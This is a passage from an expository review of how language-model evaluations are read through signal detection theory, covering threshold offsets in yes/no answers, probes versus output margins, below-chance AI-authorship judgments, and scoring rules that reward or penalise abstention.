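The readout is the step from the activations to the answer. In the second case, the activations separate the classes, but the weights for the answer words either do not pick up the difference or pick it up with the wrong sign. The third case rules out only information that this kind of probe can find. The activations could still contain the property in a more complicated form.

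### A model that always answered YES

Villuri and colleagues adapted 600 logic problems with 30 argument structures. They gave each model the premises and a possible conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid. Each of the others differed from a valid one by a single change of meaning, usually a switch between an affirmative and a negative.

Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, answered YES all 1,200 times. Its answers alone give a d′ of 0 and, with the log-linear correction, a c of −3.1. This value of c mostly reflects the size of the test.

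The margin, by contrast, had an AUC of 0.887 and a d′ of 1.72, so the model favoured YES more strongly for valid conclusions than for invalid ones. But every margin was above 0, and their mean was 4.6 standard deviations above 0. A probe on the activations reached an AUC of 0.964 on argument structures that it had not seen in training.

Villuri and colleagues then fitted a single new threshold. They chose the best value on 29 of the argument structures, applied it to the 30th, and repeated this for each structure. The threshold was about 2.93 instead of 0, and accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. This matches signal detection theory, under which a d′ of 1.72 and a criterion at the midpoint should give an accuracy of Φ(1.72/2), or 81%, on an evenly mixed test. The new threshold therefore did about as well as any threshold on the margin could. The probe was right on 90% of the problems, so some information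 was still missing from the margin.

Setting the threshold at the median margin worked equally well without using any correct answers, but it required knowing that half of the conclusions were valid. If only a tenth had been valid, a threshold at the median would still have produced YES half the time. Estimating the model's preference from prompts with no real content gave an accuracy of only 56%.

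Four worked examples in the prompt had much the same effect as the new threshold. They moved the mean margin from 4.64 to 0.01 standard deviations above 0 and raised accuracy to about 82%. The AUC barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.893. The ranking of problems changed somewhat (the two rankings had a correlation of 0.79), so the examples did more than lower every margin by the same amount.

The offset depended heavily on the prompt. Across 90 combinations of five models, wordings, answer words and option orders, accuracy fell as the size of the offset grew (rank correlation −0.93). When the offset exceeded about two standard deviations, accuracy was at chance, however well the margin ranked the problems. A threshold fitted for one wording gave the 0.6B model 77–83% accuracy on wordings with similar offsets, but only 63–75% on wordings whose offsets differed by two standard deviations. The 0.6B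 base model already had an offset of 2.6 standard deviations, so the offset did not originate in post-training.

Larger models had almost no offset on the standard prompt, but the 8B model had a different problem.

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free answer | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, forced choice between YES and NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy, fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
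| Margin AUC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Probe AUC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The 8B model wrote neither YES nor NO in 113 of its 1,200 free answers, which the researchers marked wrong. It was right on 93.7% of the rest. Comparing the probabilities of the two words gave 94.3% accuracy even without a new threshold, so neither the threshold nor the model's grasp of the problems explains the low free-answer score. An evaluator who saw only the free-answer scores might have concluded that the 8B model was worse at logic than the 4B one.

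A second task tested whether this method would find hidden information where there was none. The prompt described an ant's moves on a grid, such as three units left and two units up, and the model had to say whether a given final position was correct. Each wrong position was the correct endpoint of another path, so the position alone gave no clue. The 0.6B model again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six steps, the margin had an AUC of 0.54 and the probe 0.58, which suggests the model had not worked out the answer. On paths of two or three steps, the values were 0.59 and 0.70, so the model had partly worked it out.

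The logic problems did contain such clues. A probe given the activations for a conclusion without its premises still had an AUC of 0.82, probably because many of the altered conclusions were implausible in themselves. The overall AUC of 0.96 therefore overstates how well the model followed the logic. The best evidence that it followed the logic at all comes from conclusions in which two things had swapped roles. The probe's AUC on these was 0.92 with the premises and only 0.59 without them.

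### Sensitivity below chance

A threshold offset cannot explain an AUC below 0.5. Adding the same amount to every margin leaves the items in the same order, so the AUC, which is the chance that a signal item outranks a noise item, stays the same. Laubrock makes this point against the threshold account in *Represented but misread*, where several models ranked human-written texts as more AI-like than AI-written ones.

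He tested six open-weight base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, along with their post-trained versions, on three sets of German texts. The margin was the log probability of "KI" (AI) minus that of "Mensch" (human), averaged over both orders of the options. He calculated d′ from the AUC using the inverted forced-choice formula, d′ = √2 × z(AUC). The table shows some of the results.

| Model and texts | d′, base model | d′, post-trained model |
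|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, newspaper articles | −0.36 | −1.01 |
| Gemma 3 12B, chat messages | −0.36 | −0.81 |
| Gemma 3 12B, textbook summaries | 1.64 | 0.68 |
| OLMo 2 7B, chat messages | −0.07 | 0.28 |

A d′ of −1.01 corresponds to an AUC of 0.24, which means that, given one article by a person and one by an AI, the post-trained Qwen3 8B would rate the human article as more AI-like about 76% of the time.

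Using the AUC matters here because, if the spreads are unequal, a d′ calculated from a single pair of rates can fall below 0 just because of where the criterion is set. For example, a model with an ROC slope of 0.7 and an AUC of 0.60 could have a hit rate of 91% and a false-alarm rate of 93%, which gives a d′ of about −0.14.

The models had the information they needed to tell human from AI texts. Probes separated the two with a median d′ of 1.35 for the chat messages, 2.66 for the newspaper articles and 3.70 for the textbook summaries. Simple classifiers based on word frequencies did as well or better, so the texts differed mostly in vocabulary and style.

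Post-training lowered d′ by an average of 0.34 across the six model families, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.56. The average fall was 0.29 when two more versions of the prompt were included. However, d′ fell with all three prompts in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and text type.

To find where the change occurred, Laubrock copied activations between two versions of the same model. Apertus 1.5 8B had a d′ of 0.43 on the textbook summaries as a base model and −0.04 after its first stage of post-training. Halfway through the network, replacing the base model's activations for the summary with the later version's left its d′ at 0.43. Replacing those for the question and answer cue that followed lowered it to −0.42. At that depth, the two versions therefore differed mainly in how they used the text when processing the question. In earlier layers, the activations for the summary also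 accounted for part of the change.

Post-training had the opposite effect on a different judgment. Laubrock asked the models whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Probes separated true statements from false ones perfectly in every base model, but some base models answered poorly. Post-training raised Apertus's d′ from −0.88 to 4.54, the maximum the test could measure, and OLMo 2 7B's from 0.80 to 3.10. A probe trained on statements without "not" ranked the negated ones in the wrong order in both of these base models, which suggests that the models represented whether the city and country belonged together but did not account for the negation.

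The difference may come from the training data. The post-training data of OLMo 2 and Apertus included thousands of requests to judge statements as true or false, but a search found no requests to judge whether a text was written by AI. Laubrock tested this explanation by training the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus about 2,000 authorship judgments of news articles, with correct labels in one condition and random labels in another.

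| Test texts | d′, no judgments added | d′, random labels | d′, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other news articles from the same sources | −0.30 | 0.13 | 4.28 |
| Newspaper articles | −0.06 | −0.06 | 2.18 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 0.03 | 1.39 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.21 | −0.58 |

Training on correct labels greatly improved the model's judgments of articles and summaries but pushed its judgments of chat messages below chance. A probe trained on the chat messages still worked about as well as it had before this training, with a d′ of 1.32 compared with 1.42. The judgments of chat probably fell below chance because AI-written news and AI-written chat differ from human writing in different ways. A probe for news authorship in the base model also ranked the chat messages in the wrong order. Its scores predicted the trained model's answers about individual messages, with a rank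 correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.04 when the model was trained on random labels.

Sensitivity can therefore fall below chance without a reversed judgment inside the model, if it applies cues that are valid for one kind of text to another kind where they mislead. The study shows that a small amount of training can set the direction of a judgment. It does not establish why ordinary post-training made authorship judgments worse, because the ordinary conversations alone did not reproduce the decline.

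In the logic experiments, Villuri and colleagues also replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters. With one order of the options, the 4B model's margin had an AUC of 0.03, which means that it separated the conclusions almost perfectly but with the letters reversed. Fitting a new threshold left accuracy at about 50%. An offset was the main problem with the study's standard prompts, but answers can also fail to reflect what a model has computed in other ways, such as this reversal.

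### How far a stated base rate moves the margin

Margins can also show whether a model gives a stated base rate the right weight. If the share of AI-written texts stated in the prompt changes from 20% to 80%, the prior odds rise from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16. An ideal observer in a stable environment would add ln 16, or about 2.77, to the log-odds that each text is by AI.

When given a base rate in the prompt, Laubrock's base models moved their margins by only 0.18 to 1.40, or 6–51% of the appropriate amount. After post-training, five of the six moved theirs by 3.67 to 10.93, up to almost four times the appropriate amount, partly because post-trained models have more extreme margins in general. Naming the share of human texts first, instead of the share of AI texts, reduced the shift in the post-trained Gemma 3 4B from 10.65 to 5.61. An evaluator who puts a base rate in the prompt therefore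 cannot assume that the model will move its threshold by the appropriate amount.

### Do models know more than they say?

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for hidden knowledge of facts in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a book or which company made a vehicle. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model, added the correct answer if it was missing, and scored every candidate in several ways. They defined knowledge of a fact as the share of correct–incorrect pairs where the correct answer scored higher, which amounts to an AUC for a single question.

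Three of the scores used output probabilities: the probability of the whole answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability of "True" when the researchers asked the model whether the answer was correct. The fourth came from a probe. One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. Two candidate answers were correct and four were incorrect, making eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. For Gemma 2 9B, the probability of the whole answer ranked three pairs correctly, the probability of "True" ranked five, and the probe ranked all eight.

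Across all the questions, the probe's score was on average 40% higher than the best score from output probabilities (0.70 rather than 0.50, for example). The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. The probe probably did not favour these answers because they were unusual, since its training examples paired the model's most probable answer, when correct, with a wrong answer sampled at high temperature. If anything, this should have taught it to prefer probable answers.

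A threshold offset cannot account for this gap, because a constant preference for "True" would not change the order of the answers to a question. Villuri and colleagues argue that most of what earlier researchers called hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities. That fits their results on logic problems, where the probe's AUC exceeded the margin's by 0.01 to 0.08. But Gekhman and colleagues also compared their probe with output probabilities and found a larger difference. The tasks are also quite different, because checking a conclusion requires only information in the prompt, while answering a factual question depends on recalling something from training.

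More recent work suggests that recall is still a problem in larger models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) found that frontier models had stored nearly all the facts in its benchmark but often failed to retrieve them. When the models were allowed to think before answering, they recovered a substantial share of the facts they had otherwise failed to retrieve.

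Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*, measured how much of such a gap lies at each level. They tested five models that accept audio on two collections of recordings, CREMA-D and VESUS, asking each model whether the speaker sounded happy, sad, angry or neutral. They then compared the models' answers with those of two fitted classifiers, one using only the scores for the four options and the other using the activations at the same point.

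| Model and recordings | Answer | Fitted rule on the option scores | Probe on the activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all ten combinations | 47.4% | 57.1% | 75.2% |
| Audio-Flamingo-3, CREMA-D | 90.6% | 94.3% | 94.9% |
| Qwen2-Audio, CREMA-D | 70.3% | 90.0% | 95.9% |
| Phi-4-MM, CREMA-D | 27.9% | 35.4% | 72.2% |

On average, about a third of the gap between the answers and the probe came from how the models chose among the option scores, and the other two thirds came from information missing from those scores. The split varied widely. A better rule for choosing among the scores would fix most of Qwen2-Audio's errors on CREMA-D but few of Phi-4-MM's.

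Peng and Nuchged reduced the first part of the gap without using any correct answers. They averaged each option's probability over all the recordings and lowered the scores of options the model favoured overall, assuming that the four emotions were about equally common. This raised accuracy in all ten combinations, by 1 to 14 percentage points, and recovered 27–87% of the fitted rule's gain.

### Information that a model does not use

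An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information, but the model may not use it. Peng and Nuchged tested this with pairs of recordings in which the same speaker said the same sentence with different emotions. They replaced part of the activations for one recording with the corresponding part from the other. Replacing the directions that feed into the option scores changed the answer up to 36 percentage points more often than a random replacement of the same size. Replacing other directions from which a probe could read the emotion added at most two points. The model might still use emotion information spread over more directions than the four they replaced.

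Results in text models are similar. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B. Removing features that mattered mainly to the probe changed 6% of the model's answers, while removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's margin changed up to 27%. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a probe distinguished true from false premises in Minerva-7B with 77% accuracy, but removing the direction it found changed the output in only three cases.

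A probe can also learn to solve the task on its own. In *Decodable but Not Actionable*, Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026) ran the same probes on trained models and on untrained copies with random weights. The items were engineering sketches written out as text. One task was to tell whether a sketch had too few constraints, too many or the right number. Scores are macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and gives every class equal weight.

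| | Chance | Random weights | Trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint status of the whole sketch | 0.33 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Relation between two shapes, such as parallel | 0.13 | 0.48–0.55 | 0.68–0.72 |

On whole sketches, the probe did nearly as well with random networks as with the trained models, because it could work out the answer from the numbers in the sketch. Its scores well above chance are therefore not strong evidence that the models understood the constraints. Training improved the results much more for relations between shapes.

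The models' own answers about those relations scored only 0.03–0.34. Mistral-7B gave the same label 99.8% of the time, which looks like a threshold offset. But correcting for label preferences raised the range only to 0.14–0.38, so most of the gap had another cause.

This objection applies less to factual recall. The name of a vehicle's manufacturer is usually not in the question, so a probe must either get it from the model or guess from general patterns. Gekhman and colleagues kept their training questions separate from the test facts and compared only answers to the same question, which limits how much guessing could help. Their results are the best evidence here that a model can store an answer it hardly ever gives. The authorship and sketch results show only that models retain information from the prompt but fail to use it when answering.

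### What an evaluator can do with each kind of access

| Access | Available measurements | What they can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Full weights | Answers, margins, probes and changes to activations | Which of the three causes is most likely |
| Token probabilities | Answers and margins | Whether there is a threshold offset |
| Text only | Replies, repeated samples and confidence ratings | Whether a threshold offset is plausible |

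An evaluator with access to the model's full weights can train a probe and compare its performance with the margin's. The probe is evidence of hidden information only if it does better than the margin. Several controls can show what else might explain the probe's score.

| Control | What a high score on the control would mean |
|---|---|
| A classifier trained on the input alone | The property is easy to read from the text |
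| The same network with random weights | Training the network contributed little |
| The same probe with shuffled labels | The probe is fitting chance patterns or a flaw in the data split |
| Prompts with the premises or context removed | The answer options give themselves away |

The evaluator should also test the probe on whole groups of items left out of its training, such as new argument structures or speakers. To find out whether the model uses the information, the evaluator needs to change the activations and see whether the answers change.

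The input-only control matters most when a model writes long answers. When Villuri and colleagues had models write conclusions instead of judging them, ten simple features of the visible text, such as its length and whether it was complete, predicted which conclusions were correct as well as probes did, or better. With more careful grading of the 4B model's conclusions, these features had an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.82 for the probe.

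An evaluator can find and correct a threshold offset using only token probabilities. The evaluator computes the margin for each item, adding the probabilities of different spellings of each answer word, and reports the margin's AUC and its accuracy with the threshold at zero and at a fitted value. The evaluator needs to refit the threshold for each prompt and test it on items not used for fitting. The evaluator should also check the total probability of the two answer words. Laubrock excluded conditions where this total was below 30% from his statistical comparisons.

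A margin AUC near 0.5 could mean a misdirected readout or no information. An AUC reliably below 0.5, like the consistent denials of the worker who claimed to be deaf, shows that the model's evidence separates the classes. For a model that reasons before it answers, a margin read at the start can underestimate what the model can do. With up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning, the 0.6B model got 90% of the logic problems right, compared with 81% with the best threshold.

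An evaluator who can see only the model's text can sample many replies to each problem at a temperature of 1 and use the share of "yes" replies in place of the margin. The 0.6B model's fitted threshold of 2.93 corresponds to a 95% probability of YES, so a borderline problem would produce NO in about one reply in 20. Invalid conclusions would produce NO more often than that, and valid ones less often. Telling these rates apart for a single problem could take hundreds of samples, but fewer per problem may be enough to estimate the AUC over a large test.

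Confidence ratings are easier to collect, and Laubrock used them in a pilot study that gave four commercial models chat messages written by people, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. None of the models identified more than 16% of the AI messages as AI. When he ranked the messages by the models' stated confidence, Claude Opus 4.6 had an AUC between 0.69 and 0.90, depending on the prompt, so its low detection rate was partly due to a strict threshold for calling a message AI. GPT-5.4-mini had an AUC between 0.20 and 0.34, and changing its threshold could not correct that.

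## Scoring "I don't know"

A model that is allowed to reply "I don't know" has a threshold for answering at all, as well as one for choosing between answers. Two models with the same knowledge can get different scores because one attempts more questions. Exams for people have the same problem, and examiners often address it by deducting marks for wrong answers. If a question has five options and a wrong answer loses a quarter of a mark, a blind guess scores zero on average, because 1/5 × 1 − 4/5 × 0.25 = 0.

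*No Special K!* (2007) describes experiments that varied this penalty on the Scholastic Aptitude Test, an American college entrance exam, to change how willing people were to answer. The low-incentive condition used the quarter-mark deduction. The paper analyses the results with type-2 signal detection theory, which treats right answers as the signal and wrong ones as the noise, as in Cacioli's temperature study. Sensitivity therefore describes how well people recognise their own errors, not how much they know.

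### Free and forced report

Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, distinguish two ways of scoring memory. Quantity is the share of all the items to be remembered that a person reports correctly, and accuracy is the share of the reported items that are correct. A witness who names three of the five people at an event, and no one else, scores 60% on quantity and 100% on accuracy. If the witness also names someone who was not there, accuracy falls to 75% and quantity stays at 60%. Language-model leaderboards usually report quantity, the share of all questions answered correctly, under the name "accuracy".

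The two measures are the same under forced report, where people must answer every question, and differ only when people can choose not to answer. This helped Koriat and Goldsmith explain a puzzle in memory research. Laboratory studies found that people remember more when they pick from a list than when they recall freely, while researchers who worked with eyewitnesses trusted free recall more. The laboratory tests usually required an answer to every item, whereas the witnesses could leave things out.

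In three experiments, Koriat and Goldsmith varied the test format and the option to skip items separately. Some participants had to recall every item, for example, while others could skip items on a recognition test. When both groups were free to skip, recall and recognition were almost equally accurate. The option to skip improved accuracy by 61–89% for recall and 15–38% for recognition. The eyewitness researchers' advantage therefore came from letting people skip items rather than from recall itself.

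In one condition a wrong answer cost as much as a right one earned, and in another a single wrong answer forfeited all of a participant's winnings. The harsher rule raised accuracy substantially, and a quarter of the participants under it made no errors, but it also reduced the number of correct answers. Caution was reasonable under that rule, because someone with n answers they are certain of gains on average from adding another only if its chance of being right is above n/(n + 1), which is 90% for a person with nine certain answers.

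### When an answer is worth giving

A fixed penalty gives a simpler rule. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and an error costs L points. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is p − (1 − p)L. This is above zero when:

p > L/(1 + L)

Calling the right-hand side t and solving for L gives the penalty that makes any chosen t the best threshold:

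L = t/(1 − t)

A threshold of 0.5 requires a penalty of 1, a threshold of 0.75 requires 3, and a threshold of 0.9 requires 9. The table applies the 0.75 threshold to three questions that a model has chances of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 of answering correctly.

| | Expected score with a penalty of 3 | Expected number correct |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 (0.9) | 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Question 2 (0.6) | 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 | 0.6 |
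| Question 3 (0.3) | 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 | 0.3 |
| Answering all three | −1.8 | 1.8 |
| Answering only the first | 0.6 | 0.9 |

With the penalty, the model does best by answering only the first question. Plain accuracy, the number correct divided by the number of questions, would be 60% if it answered all three and 30% if it answered only the first.

An evaluator can also reward abstention instead of penalising errors, by giving 1 point for a correct answer, t for an abstention and 0 for an error. This produces the same threshold and ranking, because each question's score is its score under the penalty multiplied by (1 − t), plus t. In the example, answering only the first question would earn 0.9 + 0.75 + 0.75 = 2.4 points, and answering all three would earn 1.8.

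### Why plain accuracy rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare language models to students who bluff in exams in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew, and in three attempts it gave three different wrong dates. They then imagine two models that are identical except that the first always admits uncertainty and the second guesses instead. When an abstention scores the same as an error, the second model will outscore the first. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so they tend to favor models that guess.

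*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a 2026 paper in *Nature*, reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found only one, WildBench, that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Under WildBench's grading instructions, "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer containing factual errors.

The paper also gives an example of two models whose ranking reverses when neither may abstain. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and o4-mini answered the 4,326 factual questions in SimpleQA, first with no rule about abstaining and then with an instruction never to abstain.

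| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage, free reply | 36.8% | 97.4% |
| Correct, as a share of all questions | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 43.5% | 21.1% |
| Forced accuracy | 21.8% | 20.2% |

o4-mini has the higher plain accuracy, but it answers more than three quarters of the questions incorrectly. GPT-5-mini is slightly more capable by forced accuracy, which is measured by making the model answer every question. Forcing an answer added only 5.8 points to GPT-5-mini's score, so it would have been right on roughly 9% of the questions it declined.

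These figures allow a rough type-2 analysis if we assume that GPT-5-mini's answers stayed the same between the two runs. It answered 73% of the questions it could get right and 27% of those it would get wrong, which gives a d′ of 1.25 and a c of 0. That criterion is too liberal for a test with penalties. Questions it would get wrong outnumber the others by 3.6 to 1, so with a penalty of 1 the best criterion is ln 3.6 / 1.25, or about 1.0. Using that criterion would raise its score from −4.8 points per 100 questions to about +3.6.

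Plain accuracy can also discourage developers from reducing errors. The *Nature* paper tested a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. The safeguard lowered plain accuracy for all four models, including GPT-5, which fell from 49% to 42%. When scoring included a penalty of 1 for each error, the safeguard raised all four scores, and GPT-5's rose from 0.05 to 0.28.

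Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the scoring rule in the prompt so that a model can adjust to it. When they did, the four models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have scored higher by never answering. The *Nature* paper acknowledges that real users rarely state a threshold, which limits how much such a test reveals about ordinary use.

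### The OpenAI and Anthropic cross-evaluation

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. OpenAI (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined up to 70% of the questions in its hallucination tests, which did not allow web browsing. On questions about real people, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined far less often, and o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models but also made more errors.

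OpenAI took the Claude models' abstentions as a sign that they were aware of their uncertainty. But in OpenAI's own SimpleQA results, the ratio of correct to incorrect answers was about the same for the two Claude models as for o3, which attempted nearly every question. If all three models had known the same amount and the Claude models had declined the questions they were likely to get wrong, the answers they did give should have been more accurate than o3's.

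Suppose one model answers all 100 questions and gets 50 right, while another answers only 30 and gets 15 right. The second model may know less than the first, or just as much. If it would have got only 7 of the other 70 right, its accuracy when forced to answer every question is 22%. It then knows much less than the first model, but it mostly declines questions it would get wrong. If it would have got 35 of the 70 right, it knows as much as the first model, and its abstentions are unrelated to what it knows. Forcing it to guess on each declined question would distinguish the two cases.

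The results by topic suggest that the abstentions were at least partly related to difficulty. Sonnet 4 declined 81% of music questions and 33% of history questions, and music was among the hardest topics for nearly all the models. But even after declining so many music questions, Sonnet 4 answered only 25% of the remaining ones correctly.

OpenAI also counted as abstentions some replies that had little to do with uncertainty. For example, Sonnet 4 declined to name the building where a well-known YouTuber got married, citing privacy, while Opus 4 answered correctly. A model might refuse in the same way even when told to guess, and counting that refusal as "I don't know" would understate how often the model was confident.

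### Does abstention follow the stated threshold?

A model that abstains often under a stated rule may be following the rule or only responding to the mention of abstention. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tried to distinguish these. To follow a threshold, a model must be able to abstain, have a usable estimate of its chance of being right, and compare that estimate with the threshold. Moon tested each requirement on the same short factual questions.

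The main tests used four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3), each at three stages of post-training. The prompts used Kalai and colleagues' wording: the model should abstain if its probability of being correct is below t, and abstaining earns a credit of t. In half the conditions, Moon added one line asking for only an answer or the words "I abstain". The table shows average abstention rates on 500 questions.

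| Prompt | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the added line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The added line raised abstention from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. With the line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.4 to 1.2). Without it, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points, although the rule requires abstention to rise with the threshold.

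Abstention with the line was already at 93%, so it had little room to rise. But it also rose little, by at most 3.4 points, in four other models that abstained on only 38–66% of questions with the line.

The line both names the abstention reply and restricts the format. Asking only for a short reply lowered abstention to 9% at a threshold of 0.75, while giving permission to say "I don't know", without any threshold, raised it to 55%. Naming the option therefore probably matters more than restricting the format. The phrasing of the rule also mattered, since two paraphrases of the same 0.75 threshold produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%.

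#### The monotonicity check

An average can hide inconsistent decisions, so Moon also followed individual questions across thresholds. If a model following the rule declines a question at t = 0.5, its estimated chance of being right must be below 0.5, so it should also decline that question at 0.75 and 0.9. A model that instead answers at a higher threshold cannot be applying the rule to a fixed estimate.

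Without the added line, and with five thresholds from 0.5 to 0.99, the 12 versions broke this pattern on an average of 13.5% of questions, ranging from 1.4% to 40.1%. Random variation in the decisions could cause some reversals, and the stated threshold might change a model's estimate. Neither possibility would make it easier to interpret the abstentions as following the rule.

With the line, reversals were much rarer, at 0.2–7.6% of questions. This is only limited reassurance, since a model that always abstained would pass the check perfectly. OLMo 3's final version declined 483 of the 500 questions, as it would if it believed each answer had less than an even chance of being right. That belief would have been correct on average, since its forced answers to those questions were right 32% of the time. But the external threshold described below showed that models could answer many of the questions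 they declined.

#### Supplying the probability

A model might fail to follow the threshold because it can't estimate how likely its answer is to be correct. To remove this difficulty, Moon showed the models one of their own answers, stated the probability that it was correct, repeated the scoring rule and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. If the stated probability is 80%, the model should answer at t = 0.5 and abstain at t = 0.9.

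Moon measured how much the probability of giving the answer fell between those two thresholds when the stated chance was 60%, 70%, 80% or 85%. He then subtracted the fall when the chance was 20%, 40% or 95%, where the correct decision is the same at both thresholds. A model that follows the rule exactly scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0. A model that responds gradually around the right thresholds could score about 0.22, but the 12 versions averaged 0.037.

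Poor self-knowledge therefore cannot be the only reason for the failure, at least in OLMo 3, which gave the stated probability a lot of weight. Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 gave their own opinion of the answer about as much weight as the stated probability, so their results are harder to interpret. The models also did better when the prompt described the decision without an actual question and answer, averaging 0.182.

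Models that passed this test did not always abstain sensibly either. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4 scored 0.31, but with the added line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points.

#### Applying the threshold outside the model

The evaluator, rather than the model, can decide whether to give an answer. Moon had each version answer every question, then asked it in a new conversation whether the answer was correct and recorded the probability it assigned to "True". A fitted curve converted this probability into an estimated chance of being correct, based on how often answers with similar probabilities had been correct. A program then released the answer only if the estimate was above t.

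| Threshold | Coverage: added line | Coverage: external threshold | Accuracy on answered: added line | Accuracy on answered: external threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 46% | 82% | 71% |
| 0.75 | 9% | 17% | 84% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 4% | 81% | 89% |

Coverage now falls as the threshold rises, as it must by design. At t = 0.5, the external threshold scored 0.067 higher than the added line on the scale where an abstention earns t, and scored higher for all 12 versions. It released many more answers, and most of them were right. At 0.75 the difference was too small to distinguish from zero, and at 0.9 both methods scored within 0.01 of always abstaining.

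The fitted curve did not transfer reliably to other questions. The results above used correct answers from the same 500 questions, half from TriviaQA and half from PopQA, which includes many obscure facts. When Moon fitted the curve on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, the program released 29% of the answers at t = 0.75 and scored below always abstaining and 0.071 below the added line. In the other direction, the curve was too cautious, which did less damage, and the external threshold still beat the added line at t = 0.5. Fitting the curve on easy questions will tend to make the program release too many answers to hard ones.

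Moon also trained a version of OLMo 3 on thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. It answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. A second version, trained on four thresholds, fixed that problem and answered 64%, 27% and 5% of questions at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.75. But when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt, the second version went back to answering 93% of the questions at 0.75.

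### Penalties and rewards in other models

Larger models can also ignore penalties. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces RiskEval, a test in which the prompt states a penalty of between 0.1 and 100 points for a wrong answer. At the highest penalty, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 99%. The models, which included Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, hardly changed how often they abstained as the penalty changed. Telling them to use their own confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

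Wang and colleagues also applied the correct threshold afterwards to the models' stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, this improved the scores of all ten models at penalties of 10 or more. On a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty, Gemini 3 Flash went from −0.52 to −0.17, and GPT-5-nano from −0.69 to almost 0. But none of the ten scores rose above 0, which is what a model would get by always abstaining, because the models' stated confidence was too high for the threshold to work well.

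Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, found that the reward for abstaining had much more influence than the penalty for errors. They let a model answer or abstain and then, if it had abstained, required a best guess. The guess shows whether the model withheld an answer that was right or one that was wrong. Their prompt stated payoffs for a correct answer (α), an error (−β) and an abstention (γ), for which the best rule is to answer when:

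p > (β + γ)/(α + β)

The published results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA also allow an estimate of d′ and c, again with right answers as the signal.

| Correct, error, abstention | Answer if p is above | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, −1, +0.4 | 0.70 | 90% | 52% | 1.23 | −0.66 |
| +100, −1, +0.4 | 0.01 | 94% | 60% | 1.32 | −0.91 |
| +1, −100, +0.4 | 0.99 | 91% | 53% | 1.25 | −0.69 |
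| +1, −1, +40 | Never | 68% | 22% | 1.22 | 0.15 |

Increasing the reward for abstaining a hundredfold moved c by 0.81 and left d′ almost unchanged, so the model became more cautious but no better at recognising its errors. Increasing the penalty for errors by the same factor had no noticeable effect, although it should have made the model abstain on nearly everything. The model also responded far too little to the reward. When an abstention earns 40 points and a correct answer earns 1, a model should never answer, but these rates imply that GPT-5 mini still answered about 43% of the questions.

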